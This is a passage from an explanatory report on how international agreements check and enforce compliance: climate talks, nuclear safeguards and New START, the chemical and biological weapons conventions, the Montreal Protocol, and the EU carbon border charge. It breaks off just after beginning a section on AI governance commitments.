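The failure did not change any country's legal duties under the Paris Agreement, and governments still adopted 46 decisions on narrower subjects. They agreed on guidance for carbon markets, extended a programme for workers who lose their jobs in the energy transition, and moved the Adaptation Fund from the Kyoto Protocol's rules to those of the Paris Agreement. About 80 countries backed the electricity target as a voluntary initiative.

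The funding decisions were weaker. Countries had promised in 2025 to triple funding for climate adaptation by 2035, but in Antalya they could not agree on a baseline, so the promise has no defined amount. New pledges to the Adaptation Fund came to about $50 million, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029. A separate fund for climate damage had received requests for about $2.8 billion from 119 developing countries.

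Governments will return to the unresolved issues at COP32 in Addis Ababa in November 2027. At current rates, the world will emit about 40 Gt of CO₂ between COP31 and COP32.

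## How arms control treaties check compliance

Reviewers under the Paris Agreement work mainly from what governments report about themselves. Arms control negotiators usually assume a government that cheats will also lie about it, so the stronger treaties let outsiders test what each state declares. These checks have worked well on things inspectors can count at a known place, but badly when a government hid an entire programme or stopped letting inspectors in.

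### From declaration to referral

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised never to build them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise through a system called safeguards. In June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force.

Each state starts by declaring how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and where. Inspectors then measure the material for themselves. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains why they track the material: it is the hardest part of a nuclear weapon to obtain, and because it is rare and radioactive, it is unusually easy to follow. The basic calculation resembles a bank reconciliation:

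material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg. It should have 110 kg left, so if inspectors find 104 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, or the measurements may be slightly off. If the combined measurement error is typically 8 kg, which is 1% of what the plant receives, a 6 kg gap doesn't prove that anyone took plutonium. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a real loss, with false alarms only 5% of the time, the loss must be at least 3.3 times the typical error, or about 26 kg.

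That would be enough for several bombs. The IAEA measures losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for waste in processing. It also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts |
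|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, as pure compounds such as oxides | Same | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors should ideally detect a diversion of nuclear material in about the time it takes to make weapon parts from it. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, has studied whether safeguards are fast enough to do this. For one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, the goal is detection within one month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that July. The agency estimates that a state that already had the uranium in metal form could make the parts in less than a month, though it would still have to assemble the weapon.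 But even a one-month delay is far shorter than the ten-year detection lag that made cheating attractive in the earlier example.

Inspectors cannot measure everything every month, so they put seals on containers and cameras in storage halls. An intact seal lets them rely on an earlier measurement instead of repeating it, and camera footage can show whether anyone moved material between visits. The IAEA's glossary lists ways around these checks, including falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site for an inspection. An operator could also remove plutonium a little at a time, and about 0.7 kg a month adds up to a significant quantity in a year.

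Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency then judge whether the evidence supports the state's declaration. If it does not, the case goes to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states and can refer it to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agency itself cannot punish violators. Only the Security Council can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind all UN members, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

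### What a random check can find

In a hypothetical store of 200 containers, each is declared to hold 0.8 kg of plutonium. The operator has emptied ten, which yields one significant quantity. Inspectors open 20 at random. The chance that the first is full is 190/200, the chance that the next is also full is 189/199, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives a 0.34 chance that every opened container is full, so the inspectors have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one empty container.

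| Containers opened, out of 200 | Chance of finding a gap if 1 is empty | If 10 are empty | If 20 are empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 66% | 89% |
| 40 | 20% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Checking a tenth of the store therefore gives inspectors far better than a one-in-ten chance of catching an operator who needs to empty many containers. If each container held 8 kg, the operator would need to empty only one, and the same 20 checks would probably miss it. So inspectors have to concentrate on the items that hold the most material.

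A second visit with a fresh random sample would raise the chance of discovery from 66% to 88%, unless the operator had refilled the containers in the meantime. The operator could also take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 containers. None would be empty, so inspectors would have to weigh or analyse the contents to notice. Inspectors therefore have reason to vary their timing and methods as well as the sample.

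### Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol

Sampling works only if the list of sites and items is complete. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material it had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

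According to Baker, the older safeguards were designed around declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon, which persuaded governments to change the safeguards. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

A state that accepts the protocol declares much more of its nuclear industry, including the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, even if no uranium is present. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared nuclear facilities, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for dust. Uranium particles in the dust may reveal undeclared enrichment. Inspectors still need some idea of where to look, and Baker notes that they rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies.

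Inspectors use the wider access for only a small part of their work. Between July 2021 and June 2022, they carried out 2,262 ordinary inspections and 140 visits under the wider access rights, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The main benefit of these rights is that the agency can eventually judge a country as a whole. Figures for 2024 reproduced by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, cover 137 states with both full safeguards and an Additional Protocol. Inspectors concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of these states, and they were still checking for undeclared material in another 61.

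The protocol is voluntary, however, so a government with something to hide can decline it without breaking the NPT. Forty-five states with full safeguards had no protocol in force. The agency could vouch only for declared material in 31 of them. It drew no conclusion for the other 14, or for one state with the protocol, because their old agreements, designed for countries with very little nuclear material, restrict its checks.

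Baker finds no known major failures in the stronger safeguards or in the strongest systems for checking missile limits and nuclear tests, although their weaker predecessors did fail. This is encouraging, but there have been few known attempts to evade the stronger systems, and a successful evasion would not appear in the record. States that accept the strictest checks may also be those with the least to hide, a selection effect that complicates other research on treaties too.

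### Iran and the loss of access

Iran's case shows what can happen after a violation is discovered. An exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work there in 2002. Inspectors then established that Iran had breached its obligations, but the case did not reach the Security Council until 2006. Sanctions and long negotiations led to a deal in 2015, under which Iran accepted tight limits and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although IAEA reports had found Iran in compliance. Iran then gradually stopped complying too.

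Just before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or roughly ten significant quantities. A year later, the agency could not state the stockpile's size or location, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) reports that the IAEA stopped all verification in Iran under the NPT safeguards agreement after a second round of strikes began on 28 February 2026.

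The IAEA (2026) warned Iran in January that without declarations and access, it could not rule out that material had been diverted. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. Inspectors cannot tell from a refusal whether a government is hiding a weapons programme or protecting its remaining material from bombs. In either case, they cannot meet the one-month goal for detecting diversion while they are shut out.

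### New START and the end of inspections

The United States and Russia checked each other's long-range nuclear forces without an international agency. Their last treaty, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Each side gave the other a database of its forces, and every missile and bomber had a unique identifying number. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled long-range missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch for it.

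Under New START, each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, ten of these could take place at operational bases, where inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. The other eight were for sites that held only equipment not in service.

If a country had put extra warheads on 5% of its missiles, ten random checks in a year would have had a 40% chance of finding one. Over three years, the chance would have been 79%. A country that overloaded enough missiles to gain a military advantage would therefore have run a large risk of being caught.

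Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, paused in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Russia barred them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues report that both governments nevertheless promised to keep to the treaty's limits. Satellites could still observe silos and submarines, but neither side could look inside the other's missiles to confirm the number of warheads.

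New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year, but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States never formally replied. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the offer did not include verification. After the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. That condition is hard to check without inspections, and both countries can add stored warheads to existing missiles.

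The American government wants a wider treaty that covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refuses to take part at this stage, arguing that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that when the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. It also reports that Vladimir Putin said their declaration would not force countries to comply. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that there were still no negotiations on limits.

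### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visits chemical plants and watches states destroy their stocks. Destruction is relatively easy to verify because inspectors can see the material arrive and confirm that none remains. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its stockpile, the last of those that members had declared.

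The convention also lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of another to look for undeclared weapons. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No government has ever requested one. To do so, a government must openly accuse another, which may harm its own interests if the accused state has a powerful ally.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and inspectors oversaw their removal and destruction. But the government had not declared everything, and it used chemical weapons again. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed it for a sarin attack in 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

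OPCW members got around the veto in 2018, when a majority voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Verification had established who was responsible, but only after people had died, and the formal penalty was mild. The case shows that a treaty body that decides by majority can act when a veto blocks the Security Council.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors and relies on voluntary reports. The Soviet Union was one of its founding parties but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The outbreak raised suspicions abroad, but the full scale of the programme emerged only after scientists began defecting in 1989.

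States spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. Its negotiators argued that the checks would be too weak to catch violators but intrusive enough to expose commercial secrets and defensive research. In December 2022 the parties set up another working group, with verification on its agenda, but the group had not agreed on any measures by the end of 2024.

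### Showing enough without showing too much

Both American objections in 2001 can be true, although they may seem contradictory. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement must reveal enough to show that each side is complying, but not so much that one side could use the information against the other. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. If reassuring a rival requires a state to reveal more than it safely can, the two will not reach an agreement, even if both would prefer to spend less on weapons.

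New START let inspectors count warheads, which the treaty limited, while revealing very little about their design. During an inspection, the host could cover the cones that carry warheads, provided that inspectors could still count them. The treaty also counted each bomber as a single warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20. This made the treaty less accurate but easier to check, because both sides normally stored bomber weapons separately and inspectors would have found nothing to count.

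A biological weapons treaty has a much narrower range of acceptable checks. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous agent quickly with the same equipment it uses for vaccines, so a convincing inspection would have to be frequent and thorough. But inspections can also expose a country to attack, and Iran's position after the bombing is an extreme case. Inspectors need to know where enriched uranium is to check compliance, but an enemy could use the same information to bomb it.

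States can sometimes avoid the trade-off by monitoring from outside. For example, a network of seismic and other sensors can detect an underground nuclear explosion without anyone entering a weapons laboratory. Baker finds no clear violation of the test bans in force. The most comprehensive ban still lacks several required ratifications, but its sensor network already operates.

Trust in inspection has grown in stages. The IAEA inspected research reactors before governments let it inspect whole civilian nuclear industries. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker notes that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed a weaker one. This is only partly reassuring for a slow-building danger, because states have to start early enough to get through the weaker systems first.

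### Who inspects whom

New START and the IAEA differ in who carries out inspections. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared such arrangements in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, using a database at Uppsala University that covers 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

In treaties between two states, 95% of inspection mechanisms had the parties inspect each other, and only 4.9% used an international institution. In treaties with more members, 47.4% used an institution. Two rivals can exchange inspectors fairly easily, as they did under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. About 30 Americans lived beside the Votkinsk factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Mutual inspections would be hard to organise among a hundred members, and a neutral agency's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

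All ten clauses that forbid interfering with another state's satellites or other national monitoring appeared in two-party treaties, as did all seven bans on concealment. Institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

The analysis came out of a two-day research workshop and used small samples. The percentages are consistent with 3 of 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties and 18 of 38 in larger ones. Many of the two-party mechanisms are not independent choices, because they come from one American–Soviet series whose negotiators copied earlier texts. The data show which methods negotiators wrote into treaties, but not which ones caught more cheating.

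### The promise to disarm

The NPT requires most of its members to accept inspections, but not its five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain). Article VI requires these five to pursue nuclear disarmament, but it sets no date or number of warheads and assigns nobody to check. The five let the IAEA inspect some civilian material, but these inspections cannot show whether any of them is disarming. The JAEA's figures for 2024 refer to ten selected facilities across all five countries.

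The United States and Russia have made large cuts to their nuclear arsenals under treaties separate from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The limit on long-range warheads fell from 6,000 under the first START treaty, signed in 1991, to 1,550 under New START. When New START expired, Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty remained in force but did not replace any of the expired limits or checks.

Members review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) about every five years, and any country can block the final document. They last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). On 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York, they failed to produce one for the third time in a row. They could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's breaches of its obligations, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks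 even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the main cause. When the conference president tried to salvage an agreement on strengthening the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked it.

Even if the conference had reached consensus, it would have promised little on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that successive drafts dropped references to the urgency of disarmament and to a successor to New START, along with criticism of countries that were expanding or modernising their arsenals. The later drafts put more weight on dialogue and voluntary steps to reduce risk.

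The failure left every legal duty in place. Non-nuclear states still have to accept inspections, and the nuclear powers still have to pursue disarmament. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain regardless. The next review conference is in 2031.

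## Enforcement by trade penalties and payments

Inspectors can establish that a state has broken a promise, but other states have to make breaking it unprofitable. They can penalize states that stay out of an agreement, usually by restricting trade with them, or help cover the cost of taking part. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does both. No climate treaty has comparable measures, although the European Union (EU) now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making some foreign goods.

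### How large a penalty has to be

If a state leaves a coalition of m states in the ten-state example, and the others stay and adjust, the state gains:

m²/2 − 2m + 3/2

To deter it from leaving, the others must threaten a penalty larger than this. The last column shows the minimum penalty divided among the remaining members.

| Members | Restraint per member | Gain from leaving | Share per remaining member |
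|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 31.5 | 3.5 |

Three states can cooperate without any penalty, but with ten, the penalty has to exceed 31.5, nearly two-thirds of the 50 that each member earns. A larger coalition has more members to impose the penalty, but each has to inflict more harm than in a smaller one because larger coalitions also require more restraint from their members.

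Barrett argues that if a treaty deters states from leaving, it needs no extra penalty for breaches, since the worst a member can do is behave as if it had left. This assumes the other members notice a breach at once. In the example, a state that cheats undetected for five years gains 40.5 a year, so a fine would have to exceed about 200 to outweigh the gain, ignoring discounting.

The penalty can also depend on how many states have already joined. Suppose a treaty requires 10 units of restraint from each member, however many members there are. Joining then leaves a state 40.5 worse off, after counting its own benefit. If each member's trade restrictions impose a loss of 9 on an outsider, four members impose a loss of 36, and the outsider stays out. Five members impose a loss of 45, so it joins, which increases the loss for the remaining outsiders. Once five states have joined, the rest of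 the ten follow, and none incurs the penalty.

A trade penalty costs nothing if the threat of it is enough, because it never has to be imposed, whereas donors have to keep paying a state for as long as it needs a reason to stay in the agreement. A large enough penalty can also keep identical states in an agreement, which payments cannot do.

### What the Montreal Protocol requires

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The original 1987 treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

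Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They later banned imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty therefore risked losing both its suppliers and its customers, but it could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

The treaty could not take effect until at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first members were likely to be a large enough market for the trade restrictions to matter.

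Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls could delay most cuts by ten years. In 1990, governments set up the Multilateral Fund to pay these countries' extra costs. For example, it could pay the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory from CFCs to another coolant. The fund usually pays in instalments that depend on results. In 1999 it agreed to give China \$150 million over about ten years to close its CFC factories, subject to yearly checks.

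Members can also bring forward deadlines for chemicals the treaty already controls by a two-thirds majority vote, and the change binds every member without a new ratification. The majority must include most of the rich countries voting and most of the developing countries voting. Members used this power to move the end of CFC use in rich countries to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an ordinary amendment.

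When a country falls behind, a committee of ten members first looks for the cause and recommends help. A government can also report itself, which makes it easier to admit a problem early. Members can then issue a warning and, as a last resort, suspend privileges such as trading rights or access to funding. Most of the committee's work is helping countries, and Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl class it with committees that can only help, but the members' agreed list of responses includes suspension.

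Trade penalties and payments worked together in Russia's case. Russia announced in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs on time. Members restricted its CFC exports, and donors paid to close the factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. The ozone layer recovers much more slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. With current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Antarctic date is 79 years after governments adopted the treaty. The full 2026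 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) ranks it the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring and attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the band of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. NASA ozone researcher Paul Newman estimates in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

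The treaty also has a gap that no penalty for breaches can close, because it exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that companies use as raw material (feedstock) for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that this exemption is slowing the ozone layer's recovery. By their figures, reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now leaks.

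Together, those numbers imply emissions about 19 times what they would have been if use had stayed at its 2000 level and leakage at 0.5%, and this could happen even if every company involved obeyed the treaty. Reimann and colleagues estimate that emissions this high could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

### Why countries joined and complied

Barrett credits the trade restrictions and also the payments, which brought in countries that would otherwise have lost by joining. Others think the ozone problem was simply easier to solve than climate change. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to profit from selling substitutes. The ozone hole appeared on satellite maps, and the public understood the risk of skin cancer.

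The strongest evidence for the second view is how much rich countries stood to gain by acting alone. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about \$21 billion by 2075 and bring it benefits of about \$3.6 trillion. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about \$1.4 trillion for the same cost. A country that gains by eliminating all its CFCs alone has no incentive to free-ride, because no treaty could require it to cut them further.

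Self-interest can account for the treaty's first members, but payments and trade restrictions better explain why poorer countries joined and how it became universal. China and India expected to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of households, and both stayed out in 1987. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to the fund. The trade restrictions probably mattered more to South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars and also joined in 1992.

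Cheap substitutes were also partly a result of regulation. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them in the early 1980s, when new restrictions seemed unlikely, and resumed when restrictions became likely again. One treaty cannot show how much each factor contributed. Members rarely had to use the trade restrictions, either because the threat worked or because most countries would have joined anyway.

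### The CFC-11 episode

By 2010 every member was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas manufacturers had used to blow foam insulation, and official reports showed almost no production. Scientists also measured the gas at remote stations. They knew roughly how fast it breaks down, so they could estimate emissions from the amount in the air.

In May 2018 an international team reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the chemical, but those leaks should have been declining, so new production was the likely explanation. Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam.

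In 2019, researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace part of the global rise to eastern China. Emissions there had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the rise. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. By 2019, global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes below their 2014–2018 average and close to their level before the increase.

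Nobody could have discovered the breach from national reports alone. Scientists could detect it without permission to enter a factory because the wind carried the emissions to them. But detection still took five or six years, long enough for illegal production to be profitable. The fund had also paid China to close its CFC factories, but other companies later made the gas in secret.

Members never suspended any of China's privileges. Publicity and domestic enforcement ended most of the emissions, which supports the treaty's practice of starting with milder responses. However, the producers were apparently private companies breaking Chinese law, so the government had its own reasons to stop them. The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if a government broke the treaty deliberately.

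The monitoring stations could locate only part of the increase, because large areas of the world have no station nearby. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, members discussed building more stations but could not agree on how host countries would run them, the Ozone Secretariat reports.

### Paying for compliance

The treaty now also covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, countries agreed to cut HFC use by about 80% or more by 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) records that almost all parties have met their first targets. Global HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Multilateral Fund has approved \$174.5 million for the first stage of plans in 91 countries.

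Donors are nevertheless becoming less generous. In Kigali they agreed on \$695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, down from a record \$965 million in the previous three-year budget, and \$335 million of the new total is unspent money from earlier years. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that EIA, which campaigns for faster cuts, had estimated that developing countries would need between \$1.23 billion and \$1.69 billion. The Ozone Secretariat calls the agreed sum adequate. Developing countries accepted their obligations partly because others promised to pay, so any shortage of money gives them a reason to slow down.

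Payments can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Factories that make a coolant called HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, an extremely powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could meet part of their caps by buying credits from factories in developing countries that destroyed HFC-23. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories appeared to produce extra HFC-23 to be paid for destroying it. The EU banned these credits from its carbon market in 2013.

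HFC-23 remains a problem because the amount in the air implies higher emissions than countries report. In Kigali, members responded by asking for more scientific analysis and encouraging governments to share data voluntarily.

### A tariff on countries that stay out

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar threat for climate policy in 2015. Members of his "climate club" would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Harstad lists this proposal among the ways of linking climate policy to other issues so that more countries take part.

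Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divided the world into 15 regions. Without a tariff, no stable club did much more than its members would have done alone. At a carbon price of \$25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in most or all regions. At \$100, even a 10% tariff, the highest he tested, could not sustain broad participation. The ten-state example has the same pattern, since greater restraint gives each member more to gain by leaving.

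The tariff in Nordhaus's model applies to imports from non-members regardless of their carbon content, because it is meant to make staying out of the club expensive. A tax on carbon content would not affect most of a country's exports. But Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. He also starts with a club that already has members, and no group of large economies has agreed to form one on these terms.

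### Europe's border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, in full operation since 1 January 2026, taxes the carbon content of imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. European factories already pay for emissions under the EU's carbon market, and without a similar charge on imports they might lose business to factories in countries with weaker rules. Importers will start buying certificates in 2027, and their first annual declarations are due that September, according to ETV Bharat's *Why Some Indian Exporters Have To Pay Europe For Carbon Emissions* (2026).

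Suppose making a tonne of imported steel emits two tonnes of CO₂, and the European carbon price is €75 per tonne of CO₂. The full charge would be €150. If the steelmaker had already paid €30 per tonne of CO₂ at home, the importer would owe €90, and the exporting country's government would have collected the other €60. Countries therefore have a reason to price carbon themselves. The actual charge will be much lower at first, because European factories still receive some free allowances and importers get a matching reduction. The EU will phase out those allowances by 2034.

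Some governments have responded to this incentive. Britain wants to link its carbon market with the EU's so that each side exempts the other, according to 24tv.ua's *Індія кинула виклик Євросоюзу*. India is seeking recognition of its carbon trading scheme, according to IANS's *India must strengthen carbon markets as EU CBAM reshapes trade* (2026). These efforts could lead to wider carbon pricing, but governments could also price carbon only for exported goods, or companies could send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

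The Global Trade Research Initiative, a Delhi think tank, expects the charge to amount to a 20–35% tax on some Indian metals. The head of Chandan Steel, an Indian company that does 35% of its business in the EU, told taz in *Mogelpackung aus Brüssel* that some smaller European customers had stopped buying, although he thought it too early to quantify the charge's effect.

The penalty is small for India as a whole. ETV Bharat reports that exports exposed to the charge are worth 0.2% of India's gross domestic product (GDP), so even a 35% tax on all of them would come to only 0.07% of GDP. The charge could persuade steelmakers to change how they make steel for Europe, but it is far too small to decide whether India cuts emissions across its economy.

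### Retaliation, trade law and exit

Trade penalties also hurt the countries that impose them. Piyush Goyal, India's trade minister, warned that the EU would raise its own cost of living and make its industry less competitive. A charge on steel, for instance, raises costs for European carmakers, and retaliation would add to the damage.

In the ten-state example, when one state leaves, each of the other nine loses 8.5 a year. Imposing the penalty at a loss of 3.5 a year each would be worthwhile if it quickly brought the state back. If the state stayed away for good, the nine would bear that loss without any benefit and would be tempted to drop the penalty, which the departing state could foresee.

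The United States may retaliate against the EU's carbon border charge. On 8 October 2026 the US Trade Representative asked businesses how the charge affects them and "whether and what enforcement action may be appropriate", according to Akin's *USTR Seeks Business Input On The EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026). The Indian Express' *US begins probe into EU’s carbon border tax* (2026) notes that such a consultation is often the first step towards retaliation. Meanwhile, the European Parliament and the EU's member governments want to extend the charge to several hundred more products containing steel or aluminium.

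In a 2025 trade deal, the EU promised the United States "additional flexibilities." India's trade deal with the EU has a clause that may entitle it to the same treatment, so a concession meant for one powerful partner could spread to others. Each exemption weakens the threat of penalties, and some of the largest emitters are among the countries with the most power to demand one.

The legal position is also uncertain. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally require members to treat similar goods from all members alike, but allow exceptions for environmental measures that do not discriminate arbitrarily. In 2001 the WTO's appeals body accepted an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, after the United States made its rules more flexible. EU lawmakers say the border charge complies with WTO rules, but experts quoted in Law360's *EU Must Walk Tightrope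 With Carbon Tax Under WTO Rules* point out that treating all traders equally can be difficult in practice.

Russia began a WTO dispute over the charge in May 2025. Nordhaus's uniform tariff would be harder to defend because it would tax clean and dirty goods alike, and he acknowledged that trade law would have to change. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because almost every country that might have complained had agreed to its trade restrictions.

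Developing countries also object that the charge is unfair, because they did less to cause climate change and have less money to deal with it. Under the Montreal Protocol, these countries faced the threat of trade restrictions but also received extra time and financial help. Europe's charge gives poorer exporters no comparable help, and the revenue stays in Europe. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl regard coercive measures outside a treaty as one way to strengthen it, but note that many states strongly resist them.

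Penalties that fall only on members can drive states out of an agreement, because a government that expects to miss its target can escape the penalty by withdrawing, as Canada did from the Kyoto Protocol. To prevent this, a treaty has to make the consequences of leaving at least as severe as those of a breach. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions come close to doing so, because a country that left would lose access to members' markets for the controlled chemicals unless it still kept to the limits.

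## What governments and companies have promised on advanced AI

No treaty limits frontier AI, so states have no agreed penalties for anyone who builds it recklessly. The closest is a Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in September 2024. It commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it leaves out national defence and does not restrict how capable a system may become. The other commitments are political declarations, a larger number of company promises and, since September 2026, a few understandings between the United States and China.

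### Summit declarations and the UN panel

Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments that attended recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three more summits followed.

| Declaration | Who endorsed it | What they promised | Deadline | Who checks |
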